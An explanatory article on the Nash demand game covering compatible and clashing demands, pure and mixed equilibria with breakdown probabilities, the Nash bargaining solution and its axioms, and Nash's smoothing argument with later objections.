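# The Nash demand game: how incompatible demands between two parties lead to breakdown and conflict

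## What is the Nash demand game?

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players each name a share at the same time, and each receives that share only if the two shares add up to no more than the total available. The mathematician John Nash published it in 1953, and economists still use it to study why parties who would both gain from a deal sometimes fail to reach one.

In the simplest version of the Nash demand game, two people can divide 100 units of money. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands sum to 100 or less, they are compatible and each person receives what they demanded. If both demand 50, each receives 50. If one demands 40 and the other 50, they receive those amounts and the remaining 10 goes to neither. If one demands 60 and the other 50, the demands sum to 110 and both people receive nothing, although either could have avoided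 this by asking for 10 less.

The penalty does not depend on how far the demands exceed the amount available. The players get nothing whether their demands sum to 101 or 200.

### The rules

Call the first player's demand *x* and the second player's demand *y*. Besides the demands, the game has two ingredients. The feasible set, *S*, contains all pairs of payoffs that the two players could obtain together by agreeing. The disagreement point, *d* = (*d*₁, *d*₂), holds the payoffs they receive if they do not agree. The payoffs are then:

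- (*x*, *y*) if the pair (*x*, *y*) lies in *S*;
- (*d*₁, *d*₂) if it does not.

When two people divide 100, *S* is the set of all pairs of non-negative numbers (*x*, *y*) with *x* + *y* ≤ 100, and *d* is (0, 0). When *d* = (0, 0), Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, write each player's payoff as the player's own demand multiplied by a function that equals 1 if the pair of demands is in *S* and 0 otherwise.

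The feasible set can come from a trade of goods as well as from a sum of money. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives an example in which two boys swap belongings. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each boy attaches his own value to every item. Suppose Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gives up goods he values at 8 and receives goods he values at 20, while Jack gives up goods he values at 4 and receives goods he values at 9. Their gains, (12, 5), are therefore a point in *S*. Demands of 13 and 6 would be incompatible, because no exchange of these goods yields that much to both.

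The numbers in this example are utilities, which measure how much a person wants an outcome on a scale built from choices under risk. For example, a cautious person might be equally happy with 25 units of money for certain or a coin toss for 100 or nothing. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and receiving 100 has utility 100, the coin toss has utility 50, the average of the two, so the certain 25 also has utility 50. Suppose this person bargains over the 100 with someone whose utility equals the money received. A demand of 50 from the cautious player and one of 75 from the other are compatible, though they sum to 125, because 25 and 75 units of money satisfy both. This is why the general rule requires the pair of demands to lie in *S* rather than limiting their sum.

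Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so a utility of 50 for one player cannot be compared with a utility of 50 for the other. Nash sets each player's zero at the outcome in which they do not cooperate. He also assumes that *S* is convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of *S* stays inside it. This is because players who can reach either of two agreements can also agree to toss a coin between them, which gives utilities halfway along the line. *S* must also contain points that are better than *d* for both players, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain over.

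In the basic version, each player knows everything about the game except the number the other has written down. This includes what is feasible, what happens if their demands are incompatible, and how the other player ranks the outcomes.

### Best response and equilibrium

A best response is a demand that gives a player the highest possible payoff against the other player's demand. If the other player demands 50, the best response is 50, because demanding 49 would yield only 49 and demanding 51 would yield nothing. If the other player demands 70, the best response is 30, however unfair that may feel, because demanding more would yield nothing.

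A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own, so each strategy is a best response to the other. Two demands of 50 are an equilibrium. Demands of 40 and 50 are not, since the first player could have demanded 50 and received 10 more. Demands of 60 and 50 are not an equilibrium either, because they lead to no deal and either player could have gained by demanding less. The first would have received 50 by demanding 50, and the second would have received 40 by demanding 40. Each would have received even more if the other had given way instead.

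In his doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect people to play an equilibrium. Both reappear in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when he received the Nobel prize. The first concerns rational players who meet once and have a theory of rational play that tells both of them what to demand. If one player could gain by departing from the advice while the other followed it, a rational player would not follow it. Only advice to play an equilibrium avoids this problem. The second reason requires much less reasoning from the players. Large populations play the game repeatedly, people learn from experience which demands work well, and if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

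The first answer assumes that the theory identifies a single equilibrium. This is a problem in the demand game, where many pairs of demands besides 50 and 50 are also equilibria.

### Breakdown and conflict

If the demands clash, bargaining breaks down and the players receive the disagreement payoffs. When two people fail to agree on how to divide 100, for example, they are left as they were before they met. In 1950, Nash considered only situations of this kind, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the worst a bargainer can do is walk away.

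Conflict is a breakdown in which the parties also harm each other or spend resources on fighting, so their payoffs can fall below those of walking away. The same payoff rule covers this case. If a clash over the 100 starts a fight in which each side loses 20, then *d* is (−20, −20), and demands of 60 and 50 leave both players worse off than if they had never met. But the rule does not explain why a clash leads to a fight in one case and to walking away in another, so whoever applies the model has to decide the outcome beforehand when choosing *d*.

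The choice of disagreement point is not obvious, because negotiations can fail in several ways, each with possibly different payoffs. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, list three: a party leaves for the best opportunity elsewhere, an outside event ends the talks, or the talks continue forever without result. Models of wage negotiation commonly set the disagreement point at what the two sides could get from others. For bargaining during a strike, Binmore and colleagues recommend using what each side receives while the strike lasts, which may be much less.

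### Where the game comes from

Before Nash, most economists thought that theory could not determine how two bargainers would divide a gain, because the division depended on bargaining ability, which nobody could model. Nash first challenged this view in the 1950 paper, which grew out of an essay he had written as an undergraduate for a course in international economics. He used an axiomatic method, listing properties that a reasonable agreement between rational people should have and proving that only one agreement has all of them. That agreement is now known as the Nash bargaining solution. The proof goes directly from *S* and *d* to the solution, without modeling offers or demands.

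The demand game comes from Nash's second attempt, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Nash wanted to cover situations in which threats play a role, so he made the disagreement point depend on what the players threaten to do instead of taking it as given. He started from an underlying game, which consists of the things each player can do to the other if they fail to agree, and added a negotiation with four stages. First, each player commits to a threat, which is a strategy for the underlying game. Second, each learns the other's threat. Third, both state their demands simultaneously. Fourth, the players receive their demands if these are compatible, and otherwise both must carry out their threats. Duman and Trockel quote a passage in which Nash calls this a "two move game", because only the first and third stages contain decisions. The term "Nash demand game" now refers to the second move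 alone, the simultaneous demands, with the disagreement point held fixed.

Nash's theory depends on players having to carry out their threats if talks fail. By then, a player would usually rather not go through with a threat to strike or to ruin a partner's business, so Nash assumed that an umpire enforces both threats and agreements. A threat can also weaken the bargaining position of the person who makes it. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 prize, showed from Nash's theory that a threat improves a player's position only if carrying it out would raise the opponent's cost of conflict by a larger proportion than the player's own. Suppose a conflict would cost the threatener 10 and the opponent 20. A threat that raises these costs to 15 and 24 increases the threatener's cost by half and the opponent's by only a fifth, so it weakens the threatener's position.

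Nash already had his axioms, but he wanted to support them with a game. The axioms belong to what he called cooperative theory, which assumes that players can make enforceable agreements and does not describe how they reach them. A non-cooperative game specifies every available move, and no player can rely on a promise that the rules do not provide for. Nash thought non-cooperative games were more basic. If the agreement that the axioms select was also an equilibrium of a plausible negotiation between self-interested players, the axioms would gain separate support. He had both approaches in mind early on. Nash (1950), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a version that the RAND Corporation issued under the same title, already derives the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

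Modeling bargaining as a game also has a practical advantage, which Eric van Damme pointed out at the Nobel seminar. People can argue endlessly about whether a principle of division is reasonable, but it is easier to make progress on whether a game's rules resemble an actual negotiation. Axioms are useful because they may hold across many procedures, while a game's rules describe only one. Nash regarded the two approaches as complementary for this reason, and he conceded that no game could include every bargaining device. The negotiation had to be "formalized and restricted", he wrote, but both sides had to keep the essential strengths of their positions. The game also had to give a single answer, which the basic demand game does not. To get from the game back to his solution, Nash had to smooth the line between compatible and clashing demands.

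### What the model leaves out

The demand game is a very simple model of negotiation. Each player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without first seeing the other's. The players cannot talk, so they cannot explain, plead or bluff. They also cannot make counter-offers or lower a demand that turns out to be too high. No time passes, so impatience cannot push either player to concede. Binmore and colleagues see this as the essence of bargaining when both sides can commit themselves, but they add that genuine commitments of this kind are hard to make in practice.

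Two better-known models let one player respond to the other's offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, so a responder who cares only about money takes almost any offer and the proposer can keep nearly everything. In the alternating-offers game, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, the players take turns proposing, each refusal delays agreement, and the more patient player gets the larger share. In both games a player sees an offer before deciding whether to refuse it, whereas in the demand game two people who both want a deal can miss one because each guessed wrong about what the other would demand.

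The lack of talk and time limits the demand game less than it seems, according to an argument in Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lectures on bargaining. Suppose two people can freely exchange messages and proposals until a deadline, and lose little by waiting. The timing of their agreement then hardly matters, and the important part of each person's strategy is the lowest share he or she can be brought to accept before the deadline. These two minimums work like demands, because if they sum to more than 100, the deadline passes without a deal. The likeness is weaker when they sum to less than 100. Bargainers whose minimums sum to 90 would be unlikely to leave the last 10 unclaimed, as players in the demand game must.

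A sale by sealed bids fits the model well. Suppose that an object is worth nothing to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and that each submits a price without seeing the other's. An owner who asks for 60 is demanding 60 of the 100 that the sale would create. A buyer who bids 50 is demanding the other 50. These demands total more than 100, so the ask exceeds the bid and no sale takes place. When the two sides do not know each other's valuations, economists study the demand game as a sealed-bid double auction.

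The Nash demand game is a poor model of haggling over a carpet in a bazaar. The seller opens with a price that nobody expects to stand, the buyer answers with a much lower one, and each learns from how quickly the other concedes. Their demands are incompatible for most of the conversation, but this does no harm because nothing binds either side to the last price named. Binmore and colleagues use the model of alternating offers for that kind of trade.

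## Which pairs of demands are in equilibrium, and can breakdown be one of them?

When two people divide 100, every pair of demands that sums to exactly 100, such as 50 and 50, is a Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain by changing only their own demand, because asking for less would yield less and asking for more would make the demands incompatible.

The proof works for 99–1 as well as for 50–50. It even works for 100–0, because the player who receives nothing would still receive nothing after asking for more. There are 101 such equilibria if demands must be whole numbers, and infinitely many if players can demand any fraction. Crawford gives the same proof for utilities, where a pair of demands is an equilibrium if it leaves neither player worse off than disagreement would and no feasible alternative gives one player more without giving the other less.

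### When both players demand everything

Most clashes are not equilibria. A player who faces a demand below 100 can get something by asking for what is left, so a clash can be an equilibrium only if neither player leaves anything for the other, as when both demand 100. If one player demands 100, the other gets nothing whatever they demand, because any positive demand causes a clash and a demand of 0 yields 0. Demanding 100 is therefore a best response to a demand of 100, and the pair is an equilibrium even though breakdown is certain.

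If the rules allow demands above 100, two demands of 150 are an equilibrium for the same reason. But a demand of 150 can never succeed, while a demand of 100 succeeds against a demand of 0. Malueg (2010) points out in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the Nash Demand Game* that if players avoid such dominated demands (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse), two demands of 100 are the only equilibrium without randomisation that ends in disagreement.

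This equilibrium is fragile. If there is even a 1% chance that the other player will demand 50 instead of 100, asking for 50 yields 0.5 on average, while asking for 100 yields nothing. The equilibrium can also disappear if conflict causes losses. Suppose demands cannot exceed 100 and each side loses 20 in a clash. A player who expects the other to demand 100 would rather ask for 0 than lose 20. According to Malueg, the equilibrium also does not match the disagreements that experimenters have observed. Those seem to arise because players fail to coordinate on one of the many compatible pairs.

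### What equilibrium leaves open

Equilibrium rules out demands that leave money unclaimed, such as 40 and 50, but it allows every division of the whole 100 and also allows both players to end up with nothing. Knowing only that the players are in equilibrium, we can't predict how they will divide the money or whether they will divide it at all.

The players may expect different equilibria. One may demand 60 because she expects the 60–40 equilibrium, while the other demands 50 because he expects 50–50. Each demand would be a best response if the player's expectation were correct, but together they total 110, more than the 100 available. Crawford considers this coordination problem the central problem in bargaining. It persists even when both players know exactly what is feasible and what the other wants, because neither knows what the other expects.

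### Randomising between two demands

So far each player has made one definite demand. A player using a mixed strategy instead chooses among demands at random, with fixed probabilities. With mixed strategies, there can be equilibria in which breakdown happens some of the time.

Suppose each player demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. A demand of 30 is compatible with either demand by the other player, so it always earns 30. A demand of 70 succeeds only if the other player demands 30, so it also earns 30 on average (70 × 3/7). No other demand does better. Asking for less than 30 yields less than 30, and asking for more than 70 always causes a clash. A demand between 30 and 70 succeeds exactly as often as 70 does but yields less when it succeeds. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

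| Demands | Probability | Total received | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 9/49 (18%) | 60 | 40 |
| 30 and 70, either way round | 24/49 (49%) | 100 | 0 |
| 70 and 70 | 16/49 (33%) | 0 | 100 |

The players clash in about a third of their meetings. On average, they receive a combined 60 of the 100 and lose the other 40, about 33 through clashes and about 7 through meetings in which both ask for too little.

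The same calculation works for any two demands *a* and 100 − *a*, where *a* lies between 0 and 50. Let *p* be the probability that a player makes the lower demand. The lower demand earns *a* for certain and the higher one earns (100 − *a*) × *p* on average. Players will use both only if these are equal, which gives

*p* = *a* / (100 − *a*).

A clash occurs when both make the higher demand, so its probability is

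(1 − *p*)² = ((100 − 2*a*) / (100 − *a*))².

This probability rises as the two demands move apart. It is about 3% with demands of 45 and 55, and 79% with demands of 10 and 90. A lower *a* makes the modest demand less rewarding and the high demand more rewarding when it succeeds. The two remain equally attractive only if the high demand fails more often, which requires more opponents to make it. The players' expected total is 2*a*, so it falls from 90 in the first example to 20 in the second.

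### Which demands can players mix between?

The two demands in these examples always sum to 100. Malueg showed why a similar pattern must hold in general. He calls two players' sets of demands balanced if each demand in either set can be matched with one in the other set so that the two sum to 100.

To see why balance is necessary, suppose the first player mixes between 30 and 70 while the second mixes between 30 and 60. The first player's demand of 30 has no partner, because the second player never demands 70. The first player could demand 40 instead, which is still compatible with both of the second player's demands, and receive 10 more each time. So 30 cannot be part of an equilibrium strategy. The same is true of any unpartnered demand that has some chance of success, because the player can raise it a little without causing more clashes.

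Malueg also proved a converse, that for any balanced pair of finite sets with all demands strictly between 0 and 100, there is exactly one equilibrium in which the players use every demand in their sets. The full splits are the smallest case, with one demand in each set. Two demands of 100 do not form a balanced pair, because 100 would have to be matched with 0. Malueg's complete characterisation of Nash's original game covers only equilibria in which both players expect to receive something.

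Both players might mix over larger sets of demands, such as 30, 50 and 70, or every amount from 30 to 70. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, derive the probabilities for a whole interval. Every demand *x* in the interval must earn the same as the lowest demand, *a*, so *x* multiplied by the probability that the other player leaves at least *x* must equal *a*. The other player therefore demands *t* or less with probability *a* / (100 − *t*). When the interval runs from 30 to 70, each player demands exactly 30 with probability 3/7, as before, and spreads the remaining 4/7 over the higher amounts, with more weight towards the top.

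Adding demands between 30 and 70 makes clashes less frequent, but the players still expect only 60 between them. The lowest demand in a player's set never clashes, so each player's expected payoff equals that demand, whatever else the set contains. The players clash in about 30% of meetings with the three demands 30, 50 and 70, and in about 25% with the whole interval, but they more often leave part of the 100 unclaimed.

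The two players can also have different demands to choose from. Suppose the first player chooses between 10 and 40 and the second between 60 and 90. In the mixed equilibrium, the first demands 10 with probability 2/3 and the second demands 60 with probability 1/4. They clash when the demands are 40 and 90, which happens in a quarter of meetings. On average, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 60.

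### If the players share what is left over

When both players demand 30 out of 100 in the demand game, the remaining 40 goes to neither of them. Connell and Rasmusen call this "a strange outcome for successful bargaining". In their variant, players with compatible demands divide the whole 100 in proportion to those demands, so demands of 20 and 30 yield 40 and 60, and two demands of 30 yield 50 each. They interpret a demand as how tough a player decides to be. If both players are too tough, they fail to agree, and otherwise the tougher player gets more.

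Every pair that sums to 100 is still an equilibrium, but the mixed equilibria change. Take the demands 30 and 70 again. If the other player demanded 30 with the old probability of 3/7, a demand of 30 would now earn about 39 on average, because it sometimes yields 50. A demand of 70 would still earn 30, so nobody would make it. The high demand becomes worthwhile again only if opponents are modest more often. If *p* is again the probability of the lower demand, the two are equally good when

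50*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = (100 − *a*)*p*,

which gives *p* = 2*a*/100. For *a* = 30, players make the modest demand with probability 0.6 and both demands earn 42. The probability of a clash is 0.4², or 16%, about half of what it was.

| Demands | Clash, remainder lost | Expected total, remainder lost | Clash, remainder shared | Expected total, remainder shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 3% | 90 | 1% | 99 |
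| 40 and 60 | 11% | 80 | 4% | 96 |
| 30 and 70 | 33% | 60 | 16% | 84 |
| 20 and 80 | 56% | 40 | 36% | 64 |
| 10 and 90 | 79% | 20 | 64% | 36 |

Sharing the remainder thus helps the players because they no longer waste money when both make the lower demand, and because they make that demand more often. In this symmetric case, any rule that gives equal shares to players with equal demands produces the same numbers, since a remainder arises only when both make the lower demand.

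Sharing the remainder suits most negotiations better, but the original rule fits some situations. The slides for a later talk, *Splitting a Pie* (2021), illustrate the original rule with two hunters who each decide how aggressively to pursue a deer. They may lose the deer by being too timid or too aggressive, which leaves them nothing to divide afterwards.

### The resemblance to Chicken

Once the players have narrowed their choices to a high demand and a modest one, they are playing a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash. Biologists study a game with the same structure, called Hawk-Dove, in which two animals contest a resource and each can be aggressive or timid.

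All of these games have two equilibria in which one side yields, plus a mixed equilibrium in which both sides are sometimes aggressive and sometimes crash. The demand game is an exact match for Chicken if the players share the remainder. With possible demands of 30 and 70, a player earns 70 by demanding 70 against a demand of 30, 50 if both demand 30, 30 by demanding 30 against a demand of 70, and 0 if both demand 70. Drivers in Chicken rank the corresponding outcomes in the same order. Under the original rule, a player who demands 30 earns 30 whatever the other does, so the two middle outcomes are tied.

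In Chicken, each player chooses between two fixed actions, whereas players in the demand game can name any amount. The analogy applies only after something outside the game has led both players to consider the same two divisions.

If each player instead loses 20 in a clash, under the original rule with demands of 30 and 70, the modest demand still earns 30 for certain. The high demand is riskier, so it is equally good only if the other player is modest with probability 5/9 instead of 3/7. The chance of a clash falls from 33% to 20%, but each player still expects exactly 30 because the gain from fewer clashes offsets the greater harm from each one.

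### Does this explain real breakdowns?

In mixed equilibria, bargaining can break down even between people who understand the game perfectly and reason without error. It is much less clear whether actual breakdowns happen this way.

Players have no positive reason to randomise in the required proportions. Someone who earns 30 on average from either demand might as well always choose 70. The probability of 4/7 matters only because it keeps the *other* player indifferent. A common reply is that nobody has to randomise deliberately. In a large population, 4/7 of the people might habitually demand 70 and the rest 30, so anyone who meets a stranger faces these odds. Connell and Rasmusen similarly interpret their equilibria as ones in which each player expects a range of toughness from the other, and repeated experience would confirm the expectation. This interpretation is more plausible, but it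 requires a population that has settled on the right mixture, and it does not cover two parties who meet once.

The theory also predicts, contrary to common sense, that if a clash lowers only the first player's payoff, say by 20, the second player becomes more modest and the first player becomes no more cautious. In the mixed equilibrium, the first player's probabilities serve to keep the second player indifferent, so they do not change when the second player's payoffs stay the same.

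Another objection is that the players do badly. In the original 30/70 example each expects 30, which is what the weaker party would get from a guaranteed 30–70 split. Both would do better by tossing a coin to decide who gets 70, which would give each 50 on average. Most real negotiators can talk beforehand, so they have good reason to arrange something like this.

Without further information, the theory is compatible with almost any rate of breakdown, because a suitable choice of *a* gives a clash probability anywhere between 0 and 100%. Testing the theory requires independent grounds for saying which demands the players are considering.

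The economist Alvin Roth proposed such grounds in *Toward a Focal-Point Theory of Bargaining* (1985). In his experiments, pairs of people bargained over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of a personal cash prize. When one person's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, two divisions stood out: 50 tickets each, or 20 for the person with the larger prize and 80 for the person with the smaller one, which made their expected winnings equal. Roth assumed that the bargainers mixed between the demands belonging to such divisions. Crawford reports that the model's predictions came close to the observed disagreement rates of 8% to 33%, but that it did not fully explain how the rate varied with the circumstances in a later, more comprehensive experiment.

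The early fit is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the predictions depend heavily on details that are hard to observe. If one player chooses between 20 and 50 and the other between 50 and 80, the mixed equilibrium has a clash rate of 22.5% in the original demand game and about 8% under proportional sharing. Both figures fall within or very near the observed range.

Another result from these experiments looks more like what a mixed equilibrium requires. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, compares bargainers who had the $5 prize and knew both prizes with others who knew only their own, in treatments where neither side could be sure what the other knew. The informed bargainers got better terms when they reached agreement but failed to agree more often, so on average they earned no more or less than the others. In a mixed equilibrium, high and modest demands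 must likewise earn the same on average. But Roth was comparing people with different information, and he likened the pattern to models in which bargainers have private information.

There is better evidence that people can reach a mixed equilibrium in the Hawk-Dove game itself. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, people played continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Their behaviour came close to the symmetric mixed equilibrium when the experimenters matched them within a single population, but moved towards an asymmetric outcome when the experimenters split the same people into two populations and matched members of one with members of the other. Buyers and sellers, or employers and workers, resemble the two populations, so a lasting mixture of tough and modest demands seems less likely between them than among strangers with no distinguishing roles.

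## Is there a reason to expect one particular division?

Equilibrium allows every division of the 100, but many theorists have argued that rational players would settle on just one. The best-known candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, the feasible division that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. If an agreement gives the players utilities of *u* and *v*, the solution is the agreement with the largest value of

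(*u* − *d*₁)(*v* − *d*₂).

Suppose two people divide 100, both have utility equal to money, and both get nothing if they disagree. The product of their gains is 2,500 at 50–50, 2,400 at 60–40 and 900 at 90–10, so the solution is the equal split. For the two boys who swap belongings, the solution is the exchange described earlier, with gains of 12 and 5 and a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would be 56.

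### Why the product?

The product follows from Nash's axioms, which Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, sums up as four:

- **Efficiency:** no other feasible agreement would make both players better off.
- **Symmetry:** if exchanging the two players' positions would leave the problem unchanged, they receive equal utilities.
- **Invariance:** the units chosen for each player's utility do not affect the agreement.
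- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing agreements that the players would not have chosen does not change the one they choose.

When both players' utilities equal money, the first two axioms are enough to determine the division. Symmetry requires equal shares and efficiency requires the players to use the whole 100, so each gets 50. This comes close to assuming the answer. Nash described symmetry as an expression of equal bargaining skill, so the theory does not imply that a skilled negotiator and a clumsy one would split the money equally. The other two axioms matter when the players' utilities differ.

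### When one player is more cautious

Suppose the first player's utility equals money, while the second player's is the square root of money. The second player is the cautious person from the earlier example, who likes 25 for certain as much as a coin toss for 100 or nothing, because √25 is halfway between √0 and √100. If the first player receives *x*, the product is

*x* × √(100 − *x*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(100 − *x*) = *x*, so the product is largest at *x* = 66.7. The first player gets about 67 and the cautious player about 33.

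At a 50–50 split, moving one unit from the second player to the first raises the first player's utility by 2% and lowers the second's by only 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. Further transfers keep raising the product until the split reaches 67–33, where moving another unit would change both utilities by the same proportion, about 1.5%.

The same example shows how Nash's proof works. By invariance, we can rescale the utilities so that each player gets exactly 1 at the 67–33 division. The rescaled utilities are then 0.75 and 1.22 at 50–50, and 1.13 and 0.87 at 75–25. Before rounding, both pairs sum to less than 2, and Nash showed that the same holds for every other feasible pair. We then enlarge the feasible set to all pairs that sum to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Going back to the original problem only removes pairs that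 were not chosen, so by the fourth axiom its solution is also (1, 1).

The cautious second player gets less money because his utility rises more and more slowly as his share grows. His fear of breakdown cannot explain the result, since the agreement involves no risk and, as Rasmusen points out, the axioms rule out breakdown. The solution is a poor guide to fairness, since someone might have such a utility because he is poor and needs the first few units badly.

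The fourth axiom is also open to dispute. Suppose both utilities equal money again, but a new rule caps the first player's share at 60. The Nash solution is still 50–50, because that division is still available. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975 that gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have obtained. Those maximums are now 60 and 100, so the division becomes 37.5 and 62.5. Anyone who thinks that losing a good option weakens a bargainer, even if the bargainer would never have got it, has reason to reject the axiom.

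### Smoothing the demand game

To select one of the demand game's many equilibria, Nash replaced the sharp line between compatible and clashing demands with a probability of agreement that falls continuously. He then studied how the equilibria change as the smoothing shrinks.

Let *s* = *x* + *y* be the total demanded and *h*(*s*) the probability of agreement, which is 1 if *s* is 100 or less and falls towards 0 as *s* rises above 100. This could describe players who know that at least 100 is available but think there might be slightly more. If utility equals money, the first player's expected payoff is *x* × *h*(*s*) and the second player's is *y* × *h*(*s*).

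Both players will demand more than 100 in total, because below that point either could ask for more without any risk. Beyond it, a larger demand yields more if the players agree but makes agreement less likely. At the best demand these effects cancel out, which gives the first-order conditions

*h*(*s*) + *x* × *h*′(*s*) = 0 and *h*(*s*) + *y* × *h*′(*s*) = 0,

where *h*′(*s*) is the slope of *h*. Both *x* and *y* must therefore equal −*h*(*s*)/*h*′(*s*), so the two demands are equal.

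For a worked example, let

*h*(*s*) = exp(−(*s* − 100)²/*k*)

when *s* is above 100. A smaller *k* makes the probability fall faster. The first-order conditions become *s*(*s* − 100) = *k*, which gives *s* = 50 + √(2,500 + *k*). Each player demands half of this.

| *k* | Chance of agreement if demands total 110 | Each player's demand | Risk of breakdown in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 96% | 60.4 | 15.8% |
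| 400 | 78% | 51.9 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 50.5 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 2% | 50.1 | 0.2% |

The smoothed game has one equilibrium for each *k*. As *k* shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium demands tend to 50 each, the equal split, and the risk of breakdown disappears. Two demands of 100 are no longer an equilibrium, because either player can improve the chance of a deal by asking for less.

An unequal split fails because the player with the larger share has more to lose. If *k* = 400 and the equilibrium total of about 103.9 is divided 60:40, the demands are 62.3 and 41.5. Asking for one more unit reduces the probability of agreement by about 1.9%. The first player loses about 1.2 units from this and the second about 0.8, so the first would rather ask for less and the second for more. The loss equals the one-unit gain for both players only when each demands 51.9.

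The same reasoning leads to the unequal Nash solution when the second player is cautious. If the players demand amounts of money and the second player's utility is again the square root of the amount received, the first-order conditions require the first player to demand exactly twice as much as the second. For *k* = 400, the demands are 68.6 and 34.3, with a 2.1% risk of breakdown. As *k* shrinks, the demands approach 66.7 and 33.3.

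### Does the shape of the smoothing matter?

Nash claimed that his result holds for a broad class of smoothing functions, but he did not prove it completely. Eric van Damme later supplied a proof, which Duman and Trockel set out in detail. It relies on the fact that each player treats the other's demand as fixed. Multiplying the first player's payoff, *x* × *h*, by the fixed number *y* does not change which demand is best, and neither does multiplying the second player's payoff by *x*. In both cases the result is

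*x* × *y* × *h*.

A pair of demands that maximises this expression is therefore an equilibrium of the smoothed game. Where agreement is certain, the expression equals Nash's product. If *h* falls fast enough outside the feasible set, the maximum must lie close to the Nash solution.

Van Damme called an equilibrium of the original game *H*-essential if every sufficiently slight smoothing in the class has an equilibrium close to the original one. He proved that the Nash solution is the only *H*-essential equilibrium. The result does not depend on the formula in the worked example, but it does require both players' payoffs to be multiplied by the same *h*.

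### Objections to smoothing

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". In the original game, 60–40 is as much an equilibrium as 50–50. Suppose both players know that exactly 100 is available and expect 60–40. Why should they change their demands because a different game, with a blurred line, has a different equilibrium?

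Defenders of smoothing can reply that the blurred game is more realistic, because partners in a business deal rarely know exactly how much they can demand before the deal fails. On this view, the sharp line is a simplification, and equilibria that disappear when it is slightly blurred are artefacts of it. This reply is good for a business deal but much weaker for two people dividing 100 coins that they can count.

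Even where the line is blurred, the incentive to leave an unequal split can be tiny, and it is weakest when smoothing selects the Nash solution most precisely. If *k* = 1, the best response to a demand of 40 is 60.008, and the best response to 60.008 is 40.004. The second player gains less than a thousandth of a unit by moving from 40 to 40.004. Players used to dividing 60–40 might never notice such a small incentive.

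Duman and Trockel object that the symmetry of the result comes from the symmetry of the smoothing. They multiply the players' payoffs by different powers of *h*:

*x* × *h*^(1/(2*α*)) and *y* × *h*^(1/(2(1 − *α*))),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1. If *α* = 0.5, both powers are 1 and the payoffs are Nash's. If *α* = 0.6, the powers are about 0.83 and 1.25, so excessive demands reduce the second player's payoff more sharply than the first player's. The equilibrium for *k* = 400 is now the pair 62.3 and 41.5, which failed under ordinary smoothing, and it tends to 60–40 as *k* shrinks.

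In general, this method leads to the division that maximises *x*^*α* × *y*^(1 − *α*), which economists call an asymmetric Nash solution. When utility equals money, the first player gets 100*α*. Every division that gives both players something passes the stability test for exactly one *α*. Duman and Trockel conclude that the symmetric solution is no more stable than the others and differs from them only in being symmetric.

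This objection also has a good reply. If *h* is the probability of agreement, it should be the same for both players, since a deal cannot go through for one and fail for the other. But with *α* = 0.6 and *k* = 400, the first player's payoff falls as if the risk of breakdown were 3.0% and the second player's as if it were 4.5%, and these cannot both be the true risk.

But the players can disagree about that risk. The modified payoffs then describe a first player who is more confident that a high demand will succeed, and who therefore gets more. So smoothing supports the Nash solution if the players agree about how likely each pair of demands is to succeed, and it can support any other division if they disagree. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) treats incompatible demands as choices that carry a penalty and reaches a similar condition, linking van Damme's stable equilibrium to equal penalties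 for both players.

The expected division also depends on which part of the game is uncertain. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) randomly varies the disagreement point instead of the line between compatible and clashing demands. Only one solution is stable under these changes, and it differs from Nash's. Under the Nash solution, one player can expect to gain from such a change and so has a reason to cause one.

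### Rounds of offers and mistaken demands

The Nash solution has independent support from the alternating-offers game. Suppose there is a small chance after each refusal that the talks end for good. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), the game then has a single equilibrium in which every player's plan remains optimal at each stage, and this equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the chance of breakdown tends to zero. But Duman and Trockel note that models of this kind can yield every asymmetric solution, with Nash's as a special case, so this support does not single out the symmetric solution either.

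Another approach keeps the sharp line at 100 but lets the players make mistakes. In Hans Carlsson's 1991 model, a buyer and a seller choose prices, and random errors alter both prices before anyone compares them. Carlsson claimed that an equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink. Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, found that Carlsson had calculated the expected payoffs incorrectly by using one formula throughout. The errors have a limited range, so the correct formula changes with the distance between the two prices.

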